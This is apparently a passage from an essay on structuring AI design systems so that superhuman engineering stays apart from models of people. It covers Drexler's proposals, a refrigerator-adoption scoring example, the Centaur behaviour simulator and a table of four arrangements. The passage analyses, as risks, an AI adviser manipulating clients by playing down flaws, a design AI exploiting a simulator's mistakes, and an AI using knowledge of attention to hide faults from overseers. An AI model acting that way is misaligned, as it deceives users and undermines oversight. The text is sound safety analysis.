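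Only novelty that reaches the users counts towards k. A refrigerator could use a cooling material that no human chemist understands and still have an ordinary door, weight and temperature. If physical tests showed the material to be safe, the assistant would have almost nothing new to explain. Another advantage of drop-in replacements is therefore that the science can be superhuman while the assistant stays simple. But a replacement can affect the rest of a system unexpectedly, as when synthetic fuels without aromatics shrank the seals in aircraft.

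With the six-month HIV injection, the novelty does reach users. Someone who stops taking a daily pill can start again the next day. After an injection, the drug level falls slowly, so someone who stops the injections can be left with too little of the drug for protection, as happened to one woman in the trial. An assistant that knew only about pills might never ask what users would do if they missed an appointment. It would need to know some pharmacology, as well as something about patients' lives, to see that the question matters.

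If the assistant doesn't understand a design, it can only pass on what the science AI tells it. The science AI is then in effect talking to the users, and the assistant can't check the long list of facts it passes on. If the assistant does understand the design, developers have built a second system that both understands superhuman engineering and models people, which is the combination they were trying to avoid.

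Some intermediate arrangements are possible, because checking a design is often easier than inventing it. A separate program could simulate the refrigerator during a three-day power cut and give the assistant one graph. Developers could also use several narrow assistants, such as one for running costs and another for cleaning and repairs. These methods work for questions that somebody has thought to ask, so they are least reliable for the strangest designs.

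### Advice that people might refuse

In 2015 Drexler proposed rationing a design system's knowledge, but in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) he argued that a system can have broad knowledge and still keep to a bounded task. His example was machine translation, where systems learn from huge collections of general text but only translate. He expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks as large as engineering a city's transport system. Kumar and Garrabrant used almost the same example that year to explain why human models worried them.

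Drexler also wanted AI services to draw on "strong models of human (dis)approval", which they could learn from news, fiction, law and other records of how people react to events. In design work, such a model would flag considerations users had forgotten to mention, include features they take for granted, and rule out plans with side effects they would hate. That would help with Wentworth's problem of questions nobody asks, but only for effects the system had predicted. The audit problem would return if the design program had access to the model's outputs.

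Drexler proposed a way to keep advice from becoming manipulative. Let p be the chance that a client accepts a proposal and v its value if the client does. An adviser could aim for either of two scores:

score for results = p × v

score if accepted = v

Suppose that refrigerator A would save 100 doses of vaccine a month, but only 40 per cent of clinics would accept it because it is heavy. Refrigerator B would save 60 doses, and 90 per cent would accept it. The score for results is 40 for A and 54 for B. An adviser that aims for results might choose B, but it might do better still by playing down A's weight. If that raised acceptance to 80 per cent, A would score 80. A's score if accepted is 100 whether or not the description is honest, so an adviser that aims for that score gains nothing by misleading anyone.

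But Drexler's safer score also favours a refrigerator that most clinics would refuse, because it leaves out adoption (p). An AI that aims directly for adoptable designs is aiming for results, so it has the incentive to manipulate that Drexler wanted to remove.

One way round this is Drexler's own suggestion, in which the AI presents options with their costs, benefits and risks, and people choose among them. It would offer both A and B, and leave out only designs that another option beats on every count. Alternatively, people could measure acceptance themselves, using a plain description that the AI didn't write, and turn the results into a physical limit such as a maximum weight. This rewards the AI for a better refrigerator but not for a better sales pitch. It doesn't help if the refrigerator itself is misleading, for instance because its display always shows a reassuring temperature, so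 somebody would still have to check refrigerators in use.

Drexler expected commercial pressure to work against such restraint. If developers compete for customers, systems that give appealing advice may drive out systems that give good advice.

### Simulated users

Developers could add a third part to the system, a simulator that predicts how people would handle each design. The science AI would send the simulator a design and receive a list of mistakes users would likely make, so neither the science AI nor the assistant would need a detailed model of users.

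Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, tried to build a general simulator of human behaviour. They took an open language model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. All the experiments were ones that could be written out as text. The researchers kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and tested how well the model, Centaur, predicted their choices. They measured this with

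score = −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

A lower score is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent, and specialised psychological models averaged 0.56, or about 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also made good predictions for some experiments it had not seen, including one on logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training.

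Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options and switches once. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated person who followed it would never switch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tests Centaur for this difference. In one task, one option paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and halfway through they swapped. People notice such a swap after several tries. When Centaur based each choice on its own earlier ones, some of its simulated participants stuck with the worse option to the end.

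Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and it made far more errors than people do. The two groups disagree about a third task. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it didn't adjust its exploration to the number of choices it had left. Namazova and colleagues tested only three tasks, and in the one where the options swapped, they compared Centaur with a standard mathematical model of learning instead of real participants.

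Liu and Ding (2025) argued in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. Burr, a researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought Liu and Ding's work shifted the burden of proof, but noted that they had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its context intact. O'Grady (2025) reported complaints that Centaur could remember too many digits and react faster than any human.

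*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections to treating Centaur as a model of the mind, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that predicting behaviour does not explain it. These objections matter less to a designer, who needs to know that nurses will press the wrong button but not necessarily why. The failures in generating behaviour matter a great deal, because a new product has no record of earlier user actions from which to predict the next one. A simulated nurse with a superhuman memory would also have no trouble with a menu that confuses real nurses.

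Running the simulator more often doesn't fix such errors. If one nurse in ten would leave the door open, a test with 15 real nurses will probably reveal the problem, but a test with a thousand simulated nurses won't if they never leave the door open. For now, a simulator like Centaur is better suited to discarding obviously bad designs than to replacing the final test with people.

A better simulator would bring back the safety problem elsewhere. *Not Even Wrong* suggests that Centaur's real use may be in making personal predictions that make interventions more effective, for example in medicine or disaster response. A salesperson could also use such a model to find the wording a particular nurse would accept. If the science AI could submit a million designs to the simulator, it would learn about people from the answers, and its search would favour designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

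Developers could reduce both risks by limiting the number of queries and building a simulator that predicts only how long users take and what errors they make, not what they choose. The simulator would find slow or confusing controls, but it couldn't predict whether anyone would buy the product. The models in Project Ernestine were similarly narrow and predicted only times.

### Four arrangements

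Developers can combine these parts in the four arrangements below. A simulator could support any of them, and a project could move from one to another as its designs become more familiar. The ratings are judgements based on the arguments and cases so far, since nobody has built and compared the four.

| Arrangement | What it costs in adoption | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| People write the requirements for a science-only AI | Studying users is slow, some needs surface late, and writers may not ask for things they think impossible. The cost is lowest for drop-in replacements. | The AI receives the least information about people, but it may not report dangers that nobody asks about. |
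| A human-facing assistant writes them | Work goes faster, but the assistant may believe what users wrongly say about themselves or misunderstand an unfamiliar design. | The assistant can become persuasive even if it is otherwise weak, and it needs more ability as designs become stranger to users. |
| The science AI has models of bodies and task performance | Products are easier to handle and fit routine work better, but the AI still can't judge prices, tastes or willingness to change. | The AI could use what it knows about attention to hide faults, and overseers lose the clear line between physics and people. |
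| One integrated system does everything | Fewest needs get lost between parts, and the system can weigh users' wishes against what is physically possible. | Human approval becomes weak evidence of a good design, and safety depends on telling help from manipulation. |
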